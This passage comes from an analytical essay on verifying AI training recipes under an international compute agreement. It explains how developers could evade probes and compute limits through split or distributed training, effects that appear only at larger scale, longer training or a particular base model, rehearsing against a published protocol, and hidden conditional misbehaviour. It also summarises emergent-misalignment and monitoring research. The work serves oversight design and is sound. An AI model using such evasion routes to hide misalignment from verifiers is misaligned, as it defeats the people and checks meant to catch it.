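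For well-known open-weight models, the verifier could leave past training untested and test only new training. Scher and colleagues take a similar approach to compute, accepting that governments can't stop people from using models already released and instead limiting how much further training anyone may do on them. They estimate that 50 to 100 models had used more than 10²⁴ operations by mid-2025. The verifier could adopt the open ones as additional starting points and test new training on a smaller model from the same family. This wouldn't remove any misalignment already in the released model, but it would stop developers from adding more undetected.

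A model of unknown origin is harder to handle because the verifier can't repeat training that nobody will describe. The safest policy is to refuse clearance until the developer starts again from a listed model. Honest developers who had downloaded an obscure model would lose some work, but that is tolerable if the list offers enough choice.

Testing need not be expensive for small developers. Training an 8-billion-parameter model once on 5,400 examples of a thousand tokens takes about 2.6 × 10¹⁷ operations. Sixty such runs would take about 11 hours on a single Nvidia H100 AI chip at 40% of its rated speed, plus the time needed to question the models. Testing costs far more if an earlier stage was never tested, especially if that stage was part of the main training. A small company might then have to pay to probe a much larger company's work.

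Exempting small companies would solve this but create a new loophole, since a large developer could pass each stage to a different small company. It would be safer to exempt small models, or to hold the company that carried out the untested stage responsible for it, where that company is known. But any rule that covers short fine-tuning runs on large models will require reports on training far below the draft agreement's monitoring threshold, which thousands of people do.

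### A loophole in MIRI's limit on chip clusters

Splitting is already a known problem for limits on computing power. Ansari describes "compute structuring", in which a developer divides a run among several cloud providers so that no provider sees enough to report it. One model's training took 5.8 × 10²³ operations, which could in theory appear as 58 runs of 10²² each.

MIRI found a related gap in its own draft agreement, which requires owners to register any cluster with more computing capacity than 16 H100 chips. According to Scher and colleagues, 16 H100s need about a week to reach the monitoring threshold and two years to reach the upper limit of 10²⁴ operations. Chips in different places count as one cluster if their connection is faster than 25 gigabits per second or if they work on a task together.

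MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) explains how a developer could exploit this definition. The developer sets up many small clusters, called nodes, each below the limit. Each node trains a copy of the model on different data, and the nodes exchange what they have learned only occasionally, so an ordinary internet connection is fast enough. The draft already prohibited this, because the nodes work on a task together. But an inspector who found one node would see only a small cluster that looked legal, and its owner could deny that it belonged to anything larger.

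In *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, Rahman (2026) calculated what the hardware would cost. His simulation assumes up to two years of training over connections of 100 megabits per second, 250 times slower than the draft's limit.

| Training compute (operations) | Rule with this threshold | Nodes | Hardware cost | Centralised training that would give an equally good model |
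|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ | MIRI's draft agreement | 2 | $1.6 million | 1.3 × 10²⁴ |
| 10²⁵ | EU AI Act | 34 | $31 million | 6.4 × 10²⁴ |
| 10²⁶ | California's SB 53 | 4,706 | $3.8 billion | 2.1 × 10²⁵ |

The last column shows that splitting becomes wasteful at large scale. An evader who spends $3.8 billion gets a model that a single data centre could match with about a fifth of the compute. The largest figures are the least certain, because Rahman fitted the main efficiency estimates to experiments with at most 16 nodes or groups of nodes and at most 16 billion parameters. The largest published run of this type used about 4.8 × 10²³ operations, less than half of the lowest threshold in the table.

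MIRI's repair also requires owners to register a cluster if its chips have more than 1,280 gigabytes of high-speed memory, the amount in 16 H100s. Some older chips have a lot of memory for their speed, so without the memory limit a node could stay below the computing limit and still hold a large model. Rahman estimates that with the memory limit, an evader needs about five times as many nodes for a model of the same quality, and a 10²⁵-operation run costs roughly 50% more. MIRI had earlier written that the change nearly doubles the cost of training frontier-scale models.

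Either figure is modest for a government or a large company. The repair also has no effect at the draft's own threshold, because in Rahman's calculation the cheapest way to reach 10²⁴ operations is already two nodes of 16 H100s, which have exactly the permitted amount of memory. MIRI expects whistleblowers to expose an illegal network because it would need tens of thousands of nodes, and technicians to visit them all. That is plausible for the largest runs, but a two-node run needs very few people.

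*The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, says the memory limit might be a sufficient fix and lists fallbacks. These include lowering the permitted cluster size, which would make monitoring more intrusive, and asking internet providers to look for suspicious traffic. Rahman rates traffic monitoring as very ineffective, because the data is encrypted and a node may need less bandwidth than an average American household has. He puts more weight on tracking chips, rewarding whistleblowers and inspecting suspected sites at short notice.

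A probe rule could copy the memory limit by setting a stricter pass mark for components submitted separately. If the mark were 1 point instead of 5, a developer would have to split an additive 12-point recipe into 12 components rather than three to hide it. But even with 30 pairs of runs, about 9% of harmless components would fail by chance, and components that act only in combination would still pass. More generally, a verifier can do little to enforce joint testing of components used together unless it can find out what the developer actually trained.

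### How banking and tax law treat divided transactions

Rahman and Ansari both compare divided training with structuring, which means splitting a cash deposit to avoid the report that American banks must make to the authorities on cash transactions above $10,000. The law deals with splitting in two ways, and each corresponds to a possible rule about recipes.

Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2013), a bank must treat several cash transactions as one if it knows that they are by or for the same person and together exceed the limit in one business day. Three deposits of $4,000 at different branches of a bank therefore count as $12,000. This rule resembles the cumulative rule for training and has the same weakness, because it depends on what the bank knows and a customer can escape it by using three different banks.

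Splitting itself can also be a crime. The U.S. Code's *Structuring transactions to evade reporting requirement prohibited* makes it illegal to structure a transaction, or to attempt or help someone else to do so, "for the purpose of evading" the reporting rules. The penalty is up to five years in prison, or ten if the offender also breaks another law or moves more than $100,000 illegally within 12 months. The FFIEC's manual for American bank examiners defines structuring to include transactions of any amount, at one or more institutions and on one or more days. Under the rest of the definition, reproduced by the compliance reference QuickCEN, transactions can count as structuring even if no single bank receives more than $10,000 on any day.

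This ban covers the customer with three banks, but prosecutors have to prove the customer's purpose. A verifier using a similar ban would have to prove why a developer divided a recipe, whereas a cumulative rule applies to honest and dishonest developers alike.

Unlike cash deposits, the effects of components don't always add up. A bank that knows of every deposit can calculate the total, but a verifier who knows the separate effect of every component still doesn't know their joint effect. Two components that have no effect separately can have a 12-point effect when combined, so the verifier needs a new experiment to test them together.

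Tax law comes closer, because a step's meaning can depend on the steps around it. Under the step-transaction doctrine, courts may treat formally separate steps as one transaction. According to The Tax Adviser, a professional journal, the doctrine applies when the steps are integrated, interdependent and directed at a particular result. Courts have asked, for instance, whether a binding commitment linked the steps, whether one step would have been pointless without the others, and whether the parties intended the final result from the start.

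In *Commissioner of Internal Revenue v. Clark et ux* (1989), the tax on a cash payment depended on whether the payment was judged separately or as part of a whole exchange. Donald Clark was the only shareholder of a surveying company, which he gave up in a merger with a subsidiary of NL Industries. He could have taken 425,000 NL shares but chose 300,000 shares and $3.25 million in cash. The tax authority treated the cash as if his old company had paid it to him before the merger. Most of it would then have been a dividend, taxed as ordinary income, and Clark would have owed another $972,504.74. The U.S. Supreme Court held that the exchange had to be judged as a whole. It therefore treated Clark as having sold 125,000 NL shares for cash, so he owed only the lower tax on capital gains.

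Here the taxpayer benefited from having the steps considered together. A developer can benefit in the same way if its dataset has an 8-point effect alone but a 2-point effect when combined with the safety training that follows it. A rule about joint testing should apply whether combining the steps raises or lowers the measured effect, and a clearance should then cover only the complete sequence.

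Tax courts also have the advantage of judging a transaction after it is finished. The judges in Clark's case could see every step of the merger, and if a court discovers a further step years later, the state can often still collect the tax. A verifier has to decide before the full run, when a buyer's later fine-tuning may not be planned yet. Once a developer releases a model's parameters, thousands of strangers can each add a training stage.

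## Checking for effects that depend on scale, training length, base model or data

The split recipes above had the same effects in the probe as in the full run. A developer can also evade a probe with a recipe whose effect appears only with a larger model, longer training, a particular starting model or the complete dataset.

No known study has tried this kind of evasion against a probe protocol. The evidence comes from researchers who came across such effects in ordinary experiments. A developer who looked for them could probably find more.

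### How the effect of insecure code varies with model size

Schreiber and Goldstein describe their study of emergent misalignment as the most comprehensive so far. Their 12 open models come from four families and have between 4 billion and 671 billion parameters. The table shows the effect of insecure code on each model, in points on their ten-point scale. The final column gives the last checkpoint at which that effect was not yet statistically significant.

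| Model | Parameters | Effect, first seed | Effect, second seed | Last safe step (of 40) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 671 billion | 3.06 | 4.42 | 8 on both seeds |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Base | 671 billion | 1.34 (not significant) | 2.29 | 36 |
| Qwen3-235B | 235 billion | 1.02 | 1.21 | 24 and 12 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 70 billion | 0.99 (not significant) | 2.06 | 28 |
| Qwen3-30B-Base | 30 billion | 0.34 (not significant) | 1.00 | 32 |
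| Seven others | 4 to 120 billion | −1.46 to 0.33 | −0.48 to 0.35 | No significant increase |

Only DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B show a significant effect on both seeds. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a plausible reference model, shows effects of 0.22 and 0.18 points, and neither is distinguishable from zero.

The correlation of 0.67 between size and effect covers these 12 models and OpenAI's GPT-4o, which outsiders estimate has about 200 billion parameters. Size therefore accounts for about 45% of the variation in the effect between models. Schreiber and Goldstein concede that DeepSeek-V3.1 and GPT-4o alone could be producing the correlation, and that model families differ in more than size. For instance, DeepSeek-V3.1-Base has as many parameters as DeepSeek-V3.1 but showed only about half the effect.

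### Why other studies find misalignment in small models

With different training data, small models become misaligned quite easily. *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (Turner et al., 2025) extended the effect to smaller models and introduced datasets of harmful medical, financial and sports advice. *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (Nghiem, Ho et al., 2026) reports results for four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters trained on several of these datasets. After 1,000 examples of reckless extreme-sports advice, between 7.4% and 26.4% of the models' answers to unrelated questions were misaligned. When the same models were trained on sensible answers to the same prompts, the rate stayed below 0.5%. A probe test with an 8-billion-parameter model and a 5-point pass mark would have stopped this recipe.

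Schreiber and Goldstein saw the same contrast in their own models. When they replaced insecure code with reckless medical advice, all 12 became misaligned, including the 4-billion-parameter one. The effect was still stronger in larger models, with a correlation of 0.90. Their explanation is that medical advice is close in meaning to test questions about harm and safety, whereas code is not. A small probe is therefore more likely to catch a recipe whose data resembles the test than one whose data is less similar.

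The choice of questions can also hide an effect. Most studies use eight questions from the original work on emergent misalignment. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* compares them with 3,202 test items covering eight kinds of misbehaviour. After training on insecure code, eight models of 4 to 70 billion parameters gave misaligned answers to the standard questions at an average rate of zero. On the longer test, their rate of discriminatory answers moved an average of 18% of the way from its original level to the worst possible level. A verifier who used only the standard questions would have concluded that training on insecure code doesn't affect models of this size.

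Studies disagree about the effect of model size, which is unsurprising when so much depends on the data and questions. Schreiber and Goldstein cite work by Dickson on models of 1 to 32 billion parameters, where larger models were, if anything, less misaligned, though that trend could be chance (p = 0.07). In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, the average shift over 13 datasets was 0.24 for Qwen3-8B and 0.20 for Qwen3-32B, on a scale where 1 is the worst possible. Those figures come from one seed per dataset, so such a small difference may be noise.

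The clearest trend with model size comes from a different training method. Self-distillation trains a model to give, without a hint, the answers it would have given with one. In the recursive version, the newly trained model supplies the answers for the next round. *Progressive Misalignment Can Emerge from Benign Recursive Self-Distillation* (Abdel Sadek, Di Gennaro and Yang, 2026) used the word "Excellent" as the hint, with 20 harmful requests that the models initially refused. Although nothing in this set-up rewards harmful answers, after repeated rounds Qwen3-14B complied with 97% of the harmful requests in a standard test, up from 31%.

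Abdel Sadek and colleagues repeated the experiment on six sizes of Qwen3. The smallest model, with 0.6 billion parameters, became slightly less compliant. As model size increased, compliance shifted steadily upward, with a 64-percentage-point increase at 32 billion parameters. They suggest that larger models react more strongly to the hint, so each round of training has a larger effect. Part of the trend may also arise because the smaller models complied more often to begin with, which left less room for an increase. A verifier who tested the method on the smallest model would have passed it, even though a test on the 32-billion-parameter model would have led them to stop it.

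The effects of insecure code, medical advice and self-distillation each vary differently with model size, so a single correction factor for size won't work. The verifier has to measure how the effect varies for the specific recipe it is checking.

### An effect that every small probe misses

The 12-point recipe could follow a curve like this one, where N is the model's size in billions of parameters:

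effect(N) = 13.5 / (1 + e^(−4 log₁₀(N / 200)))

This is a logistic curve, which stays near zero, rises through a middle range and then levels off. The ceiling is 13.5 points and the midpoint is 200 billion parameters. The 4 sets how steeply the effect rises for each tenfold increase in size. All three values are invented, though the midpoint is similar to the size above which insecure code had consistent effects.

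| Parameters | Effect (points) |
|---|---|
| 1 billion | 0.001 |
| 8 billion | 0.05 |
| 32 billion | 0.5 |
| 70 billion | 1.9 |
| 235 billion | 7.7 |
| 671 billion | 12.0 |

This recipe passes every probe below about 147 billion parameters, because the effect doesn't reach 5 points until that size. A stricter pass mark wouldn't help at 8 billion parameters, where the effect is only 0.05 points. With the same 4-point standard deviation as before, the verifier would need roughly 25,000 pairs of runs to tell that effect from zero.

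The obvious check is to run the probe on models of several sizes and see whether the effect grows. The models should belong to one family, as in the Qwen3 experiment, because differences between families can hide the trend. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, for example, a 14-billion-parameter Ministral model shifted almost three times as much as the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3.

A rise is a warning, but the verifier can't tell from it how large the effect will become. Suppose the verifier measures effects of 0.05 points at 8 billion parameters and 1.9 points at 70 billion, both without error. If it assumes that each tenfold increase in size adds the same number of points, it predicts 3.8 points at 671 billion and passes the recipe. If it assumes that each tenfold increase multiplies the effect by the same factor, it predicts 82 points. The true value is 12. The sensible response to a rise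 is therefore to test a larger model.

Even the rise is hard to detect. With the split suggested earlier, 30 pairs of runs at 8 billion parameters and seven at 70 billion, the larger model's average has a random error of about 1.5 points, nearly as large as the effect. The verifier would need about 60 pairs at each size for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. That is still feasible for a short fine-tuning recipe of 5,400 examples. The 70-billion-parameter runs would take about 190 H100 chip-hours, in practice split across several chips.

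The series would not reveal the effect if the curve were steeper. With a slope of 10 instead of 4, the effect at 70 billion parameters would be only 0.14 points, and the results would look flat.

For short recipes, the verifier should therefore include one model near or above the size where problems might start. With seven pairs of runs on a guarded 235-billion-parameter model, the verifier would stop the 12-point recipe 96% of the time, using about 75 chip-hours. The obstacle is safety rather than compute, because the parties to an agreement may well refuse to let anyone create a misaligned model that large.

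### Training for longer than the developer declares

Some effects appear only after a certain amount of training. Of the insecure-code runs, seven ended with a significant effect, and their last safe checkpoints lay anywhere between step 8 and step 36 of 40. By then the models had learned 93% of the coding task on average, so task performance gives no warning that the effect is close. A verifier who saved compute by ending each probe at step 20 would probably have missed the effect in four of the seven. (A small effect may have begun earlier, since "safe" means only that Schreiber and Goldstein found no statistically significant difference.)

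An experiment on GPT-4o supports the earlier concern that a low learning rate can hide an effect. When Schreiber and Goldstein fine-tuned the model at 3% of the default rate, it retained 97.7% of its performance on the coding task, but the gap between the insecure and secure versions fell from 2.38 points to 0.56.

Training loss may be a better basis for comparing runs than the number of steps. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* that misalignment usually rose as training loss fell. They also trained a 32-billion-parameter model on risky financial advice with several learning-rate schedules. None produced a model that fitted the data equally well and was clearly better aligned. This suggests that the verifier should train the reference model until its loss is as low as the developer expects in the full run. But a small model may never reach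 that loss, in which case the probe will understate the effect no matter how long the model is trained.

A simpler check is to train for twice the declared length, with an equally long control run, and question the model at several checkpoints during training. The intermediate checkpoints matter because a misaligned model can start producing gibberish as training continues, and a verifier who questioned only the final model could mistake a broken model for a harmless one. The self-distilled models eventually produced nonsense, for example by repeating the hint, and Abdel Sadek and colleagues excluded every model that did so in more than 5% of its answers.

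A test run of any length can miss an effect that starts later. Testing past the declared length can also be unfair to careful developers. Schreiber and Goldstein recommend stopping early as a remedy for emergent misalignment, and a developer who follows this advice will declare a short run because a longer one does harm. If a recipe passes at the declared length but fails at twice that, the verifier should clear it for the declared length only. Someone must then make sure that the full run stops on time.

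Stopping early also doesn't always prevent the damage. Schreiber and Goldstein gave their early-stopped models hostile instructions, such as telling them to be evil. The early-stopped Qwen3-235B then gave misaligned answers 43% to 48% of the time, compared with 52% to 53% for the fully trained version and 21% to 27% for the control trained on secure code. But the early-stopped DeepSeek-V3.1 behaved much more like its control. A probe could include hostile instructions, as long as the control model receives the same ones.

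### Testing on the developer's own base model

The same data can affect one starting model strongly and another hardly at all. A striking example is subliminal learning, in which a model picks up a trait from data unrelated to the trait. Researchers give a teacher model a preference for a certain animal and have it generate lists of numbers. They remove anything that refers to the animal and train a student model on the rest. The student then starts to prefer the same animal.

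*Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) tested how similar the two models have to be. Most of the experiments used Pythia models with 160 million parameters. The researchers varied the initialisation (the random parameter values a model has before any training) and the order of the data in its main training. They also tried OLMo models with about a billion parameters. For each student, they measured the probability of naming the animal and subtracted the same probability for a control student, which had learned from an ordinary model's numbers.

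| Teacher and student | Runs that beat every control | Median gain in those runs (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia, same model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Pythia, same initialisation, different data order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Pythia, different initialisation, same data order | 16% | 1.9 |
| Pythia, different initialisation and data order | 19% | 0.8 |
| OLMo, same model | 86% | 9.6 |
| OLMo, different initialisation and training text | 37% | 2.5 |
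| Pythia models of different sizes | 18% | 1.9 |
| One Pythia and one OLMo | 14% | 2.5 |

If these were points of misalignment, a test with a 5-point limit would reject the data on the developer's own model and usually pass it on a different one. The medians include only the runs that beat every control, so the typical gain between different models is probably even smaller. But there were exceptions, including a Pythia student that gained 61.1 points from a teacher with a different initialisation and data order.

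One explanation is that the trait changes the teacher's numbers through accidental connections among its parameters. A student that started with the same parameters has the same connections, so learning the numbers also pushes it towards the trait. Hadley and Gultepe (2026) support this account in *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* with experiments on models of 2 and 8 billion parameters. When they added the same random noise to the teacher and the student, which should create more accidental connections, the transfer became 1.9 times as strong in the smaller model and 1.3 times as strong in the larger. They conclude that the teacher and student must share an initialisation. Tang and colleagues' results contradict that as a strict rule, although sharing one clearly helped in most of their number experiments.

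Sharing a base model with the teacher didn't consistently help the student in another version of the experiment, in which the student learned from the probabilities the teacher gave each possible next word. In 13 of 30 pairs of different models, the student gained more from the teacher built on the other base model than from one built on its own. So the developer's base model is not always the worst case, and the verifier should test on both that model and the usual reference model.

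It is uncertain how far this applies to misalignment. A liking for bears is harmless, 160 million parameters is tiny by current standards, and the strongest transfers between different Pythia models often needed so much training that the students became worse at language in general. However, Schreiber and Goldstein cite earlier work by Cloud and colleagues, who discovered subliminal learning, as showing that misalignment can also spread from teacher to student.

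With a declaration of ancestry, the verifier would know which model generated the training data, and should test the data on that model's base if the developer plans to train the same base. But if the base has 671 billion parameters, the probe becomes a full-size test. A smaller model from the same family can't share the base's initialisation, because it has a different number of parameters. An unfinished copy of the base may not be an adequate substitute either. In the Pythia experiments, transfer through numbers stayed weak for much of the main training and then rose sharply, so data that would change the finished model could pass a test on an early checkpoint.

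Before using any model as a reference, the verifier should also confirm that a few known tainted methods clearly affect it, and should train the model with the same method the developer will use. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Qwen3.8-27B barely reacted to any of the 13 harmful datasets, with an average shift of 0.001. The researchers trained it through small add-on modules, a common way to save compute, and suspect that the modules missed much of the model because of its unusual design. A verifier who used this model and method would pass almost everything.

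### Drawing the probe's data from the full dataset

A full dataset may be too large for a probe, so the verifier has to train on part of it, and the mix of data in that part can decide the result. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), OpenAI researchers mixed correct and incorrect examples and found that broad misalignment appeared when somewhere between 25% and 75% of the data was incorrect. In *Activation Oracles* (2025), researchers trained six models of 8 to 9 billion parameters on harmful advice mixed with an equal amount of ordinary conversation. Only one became significantly misaligned, at 18%, and the researchers attribute the weak effect to the ordinary conversation. If a developer supplied a sample with a larger share of harmless data than the full run will have, the probe could easily miss the effect.

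The verifier should therefore require the whole dataset and draw its own random sample. It should also preserve the order of the training stages, because the OpenAI researchers found that training a model on 200 benign examples after training it on insecure code was enough to suppress misalignment.

A probe should use the recipe's data without cleaning it up. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that emergent misalignment was highly sensitive to seemingly minor properties of the training data, and recommends controlling for factors such as response length. Removing duplicates or shortening long answers for the probe might therefore change its result.

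Random sampling works badly when the harm comes from a few rare examples. If one example in 10,000 is responsible, a sample of 5,400 has a 58% chance of containing none of them. Drawing several samples makes it more likely that at least one will include such an example, but a single example may have no effect in a short run even if thousands would have an effect in the full run. Searching the data for harmful content is not a reliable substitute. Abdel Sadek and colleagues found that self-distillation caused misalignment with certain prompts that looked harmless, though not with randomly generated harmless prompts.

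Some recipes have no full dataset to sample. In recursive self-distillation, the model generates its own data during training, so a small model and a large one learn from different text. The verifier can only run the same procedure on the small model and accept that the data in the full run will be different.

### Looking for early signs inside the model

If a recipe changes a small model internally before it changes the model's answers, the verifier could measure the internal change. As a model processes text, it calculates intermediate numbers called activations, and researchers can link patterns in them to traits such as honesty. The OpenAI researchers found that a pattern associated with misalignment was already active when only 5% of the training data was incorrect, even though the same models scored 0% on the misalignment test.

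Nghiem and colleagues built a monitor on this principle. For each of seven traits, including honesty, harmlessness and power-seeking, they told each model to show the trait and then its opposite, and used the difference in activations as a direction for that trait. During training, they measured how far the model's activations had moved along each direction. A statistical model fitted to earlier training runs converted these movements into a predicted misalignment rate, and the monitor raised an alarm when the prediction exceeded 6%.

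On three datasets not used to build it, the monitor missed four of 217 dangerous checkpoints and wrongly flagged five of 251 safe ones. But it gave little advance warning. In 24 runs that became dangerous, it raised the alarm before the behaviour crossed 6% in four, at the same checkpoint in 16 and afterwards in four. It is mainly useful as a low-effort way to decide when to question a model more thoroughly.

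*An Emergent Mirage*, by contrast, reports that occasional changes in two internal measures did not reliably coincide with changes in behaviour. Those measures were different from the seven trait directions, so the two results don't directly conflict, but this one suggests that a verifier can't use just any internal signal.

A monitor built for one model may also fail on another. When Nghiem and colleagues applied the best version of their monitor to a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model without adjusting it, it missed every dangerous checkpoint. After they refitted it with data from that model, it missed 16%. The monitor also failed on models that were already misaligned before training, and refitting did not restore comparable reliability. A verifier would therefore have to calibrate the monitor separately on each reference model, using some recipes known to be harmful and others known to be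 harmless.

The monitor also detects misalignment only in the model it measures. A verifier most needs to know whether an internal change in a small model predicts bad behaviour in a much larger one, and Nghiem and colleagues did not test this. Until someone does, an internal alarm is a good reason to order a larger or longer test, but the absence of an alarm is weak evidence that a recipe is safe. That evidence is even weaker if a developer has deliberately made the bad behaviour depend on a condition that never occurs in the probe.

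## Recognising recipes tuned to a published protocol

A developer who has the published protocol can also run it privately on different versions of a recipe, discard those that fail and submit one that passes. The verifier then sees only the version that passed.

A search for a recipe version that passes a published protocol can succeed in three ways. A version may pass because its test runs were lucky. It may fit the protocol's particular questions, so that the trained model answers those well and similar ones badly. Or its effect may need a condition that the protocol never covers, such as a larger model. Each case needs a different check. New random seeds will expose a lucky result, but exposing a fitted one takes new questions. Even those won't expose an effect that needs a larger model.

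### How luck adds up over many attempts

Suppose a recipe has a true effect of 7 points in the probe and 12 in the full run, so it ought to fail the 5-point pass mark. As before, the difference between one recipe run and its control run has a standard deviation of 4 points. If the verifier averages 11 pairs of runs, the recipe wrongly passes about 5% of the time. A developer with 60 equally harmful versions, whose results are independent, has this chance that at least one passes:

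1 − (1 − 0.05)⁶⁰ ≈ 0.95

On average, the best of the 60 versions would show an effect of about 4.2 points, although all 60 have a true effect of 7 points.

A limit on official submissions doesn't stop the developer from secretly running the 60 tests beforehand. For a short recipe of 5,400 examples and an 8-billion-parameter model, the tests would take about ten days on a single H100 chip, plus the time needed to question the models. Open scientific data has the same problem. According to *Dataset decay and the problem of sequential analyses on open datasets*, a repository would have to restrict access to a dataset to get a precise count of the tests people had run on it.

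The verifier can remove the luck by doing its own runs with its own seeds. The version that looked best in private then has the same 5% chance of passing as the rest. A lucky result in private helps the developer only if the official test repeats the same random choices, for instance because the protocol publishes its seeds, or if the verifier accepts the developer's own results. A verifier that allows many official attempts can compensate with more runs. With 40 pairs instead of 11, the chance that any of 60 versions passes is again about 5%, and 74 pairs would be enough for 6,000 versions.

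Rehearsal is more dangerous when the versions' true effects in the probe differ. Suppose these effects have a mean of 7 points and a standard deviation of 1.2, about the same as the random error of an 11-pair average. The best-looking of 60 versions would show an effect of about 3 points in private testing. About half of the 4-point difference from the mean is luck, so the version's true effect in the probe is about 5 points and it has an even chance of passing a fresh official test. The developer could improve those odds by retesting its best few versions. If a version that passes still has an effect of 12 points in the full run, the developer has evaded the probe with only one official submission.

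### What the theory of reused tests guarantees

A recipe that fits the protocol's questions will keep passing with new seeds, because the questions stay the same. Statisticians have studied a closely related problem, in which an analyst tests ideas on the same data and lets each result guide the next idea. *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2014) began the formal study of how to keep the results valid.

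Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, show that repeated submissions can raise a test score without any real improvement. They simulated a machine-learning competition in which participants answer yes-or-no items and see their score on a public leaderboard, but not the correct answers. Their program submitted random guesses, kept those that scored better than chance and combined them by majority vote. The combined answers scored above chance on the 4,000 leaderboard items but not on 8,000 others. The false improvement grows with √(k/n), where k is the number of submissions and n the number of items. By a rough calculation, 400 submissions would lower the apparent error rate from 50% to about 43%.

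Their remedy, the Ladder, gives a participant a new score only if it beats the participant's previous best by a set margin. Otherwise it repeats the old score, so the participant learns nothing from small lucky gains. Whatever strategy the participant follows, the reported best score will very probably stay within about (log k / n)^(1/3) of the true one, where k is the number of submissions and n is the number of test examples. If submissions rise from 60 to 3,600, this limit grows by 26%, while the possible error of an ordinary leaderboard grows nearly eightfold.

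The guarantee covers only the best score so far, and it assumes that the organiser drew the test items independently from the population that matters. It also assumes one account per participant, unless the organiser uses a stricter version that compares each submission with the whole leaderboard. A company with ten subsidiaries could break that assumption by opening an account for each. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) shows that, for the basic Ladder, the number of test items needed rises in proportion to the number of accounts.

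*Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) describes Thresholdout, an algorithm that protects a hidden test set, or holdout. The analyst works freely on a separate training set and submits quantities for Thresholdout to check. Thresholdout compares each quantity's average on the two sets. If the averages are close, it returns the training average, which the analyst already knows. If they differ by more than a slightly randomised threshold, it returns the holdout average with random noise added and deducts one from a fixed budget. It stops answering when the budget runs out.

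With high probability, every answer before then is within a chosen distance of the truth. The number of checks can grow exponentially with the size of the holdout, as long as few of them reveal overfitting, meaning a result that holds on the training set but not in general. Here too, the items must be independent draws, and the analyst may access the holdout only through the algorithm.

A fully published probe protocol doesn't meet that last condition. A developer who has the questions, the grading method and the reference model can calculate as many scores as it likes without asking the verifier. The theory becomes useful only if the verifier holds some questions back, and its main lesson is then to reveal very little about the results. Dwork and colleagues show why with a counting argument. Ten pass-or-fail verdicts can come in at most 2¹⁰ = 1,024 sequences, so a developer who bases its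 next recipe only on those verdicts can arrive at no more than 1,024 recipes. If each recipe has a one-in-a-million chance of passing by luck, the chance that the chosen one does so is at most about 0.1%. Detailed scores would allow far more sequences and weaken the guarantee.

These guarantees apply only to other questions of the same kind put to the same small model, not to a model with 671 billion parameters.

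### Private testing on an AI leaderboard

Chatbot Arena is a public leaderboard for language models. Visitors type a prompt, see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one, and the operators convert the votes into scores. The operators also let developers test unreleased models privately. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that Meta tested 27 private versions in March 2025, shortly before it released Llama 4.

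Singh and colleagues measured what a developer can gain by choosing among versions of a model. They entered two identical copies of one model, which scored 1069 and 1052, with four other models ranked between them. They also entered two different versions of a larger model, which scored 1097 and 1059, with nine models between them.

In *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, LMArena answers that the identical copies' scores have overlapping margins of error. The margins do overlap, at roughly 20 points either way, but a developer who can choose the better of two scores benefits from that error. LMArena also emphasises that it publishes only the score of the version a developer releases, but the developer can still wait for the private scores before deciding which version that will be. This second reply disappointed the software developer Simon Willison, who thinks it misses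 the paper's point.

Singh and colleagues and LMArena disagree about how much this helps. Singh and colleagues give two estimates from simulations that are hard to reconcile, a gain of about 100 points from 10 versions in one passage and about 50 points from 20 versions in another. LMArena objects that the researchers chose the spread of scores in the simulation arbitrarily. It estimates a gain of about 11 points after 50 private tests and 3,000 votes, which shrinks to zero as new votes arrive. Both sides have an interest in the answer, since LMArena runs the leaderboard and several of the researchers work for Cohere, which has models on it.

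New votes remove the part of the gain that comes from luck. Under the policy LMArena (2025) published in September, a privately tested model's score remains preliminary until enough people have voted on it after its release. This is like a verifier repeating the probe with new seeds.

Fitting the test is harder to remove. When Singh and colleagues raised the share of Arena data in their fine-tuning mixture from zero to 70%, the models' win rate on ArenaHard, a test made from Arena prompts, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, with little benefit on other tasks. LMArena replies that ArenaHard has only 500 fixed prompts and uses a language model as the judge, so the result doesn't represent the live leaderboard. The objection is fair, but a published misalignment probe would probably also have fixed questions and an automatic grader, so it would resemble ArenaHard more than the live leaderboard.

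### Fuel consumption in the laboratory and on the road

Car regulation shows how, over a longer period, manufacturers can design their products around a published test. The European Union limits the average carbon dioxide emissions of each manufacturer's new cars, which depend directly on how much fuel the cars burn. It uses values from a laboratory test with a standard driving pattern, which manufacturers know in advance.

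Under the old test, the New European Driving Cycle, official values became less and less realistic. *On the way to 'real-world' CO2 values?* (Díaz, Tietge and Dornoff, 2026) reports that cars registered in 2001 emitted 4% more on the road than in the laboratory, and cars registered in 2016 about 37% more. The International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT, 2024), the research organisation where all three work, calculated that average official emissions from new combustion and hybrid cars, on the old test's scale, fell from 146 to 118 grams per kilometre between 2009 and 2022. Emissions on the road fell only from 172 to 162 grams, about a third as much.

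A test that was only unrealistic would produce a roughly constant gap, so something else must explain the growth. Manufacturers probably learned to do better on the test, which they could do without an illegal defeat device that recognises when the car is being tested. But an honest engineer who adds a technology that saves more fuel in the laboratory than on the road also widens the gap, and these figures can't distinguish that from tuning to the test.

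ICCT (2017) found that the gap grew faster in the EU than in the United States or Japan, which suggests that regulation affected its growth. In a press release reposted by Brave New Europe, ICCT's Uwe Tietge attributes the smaller American increase to independent tests of cars already on the road.

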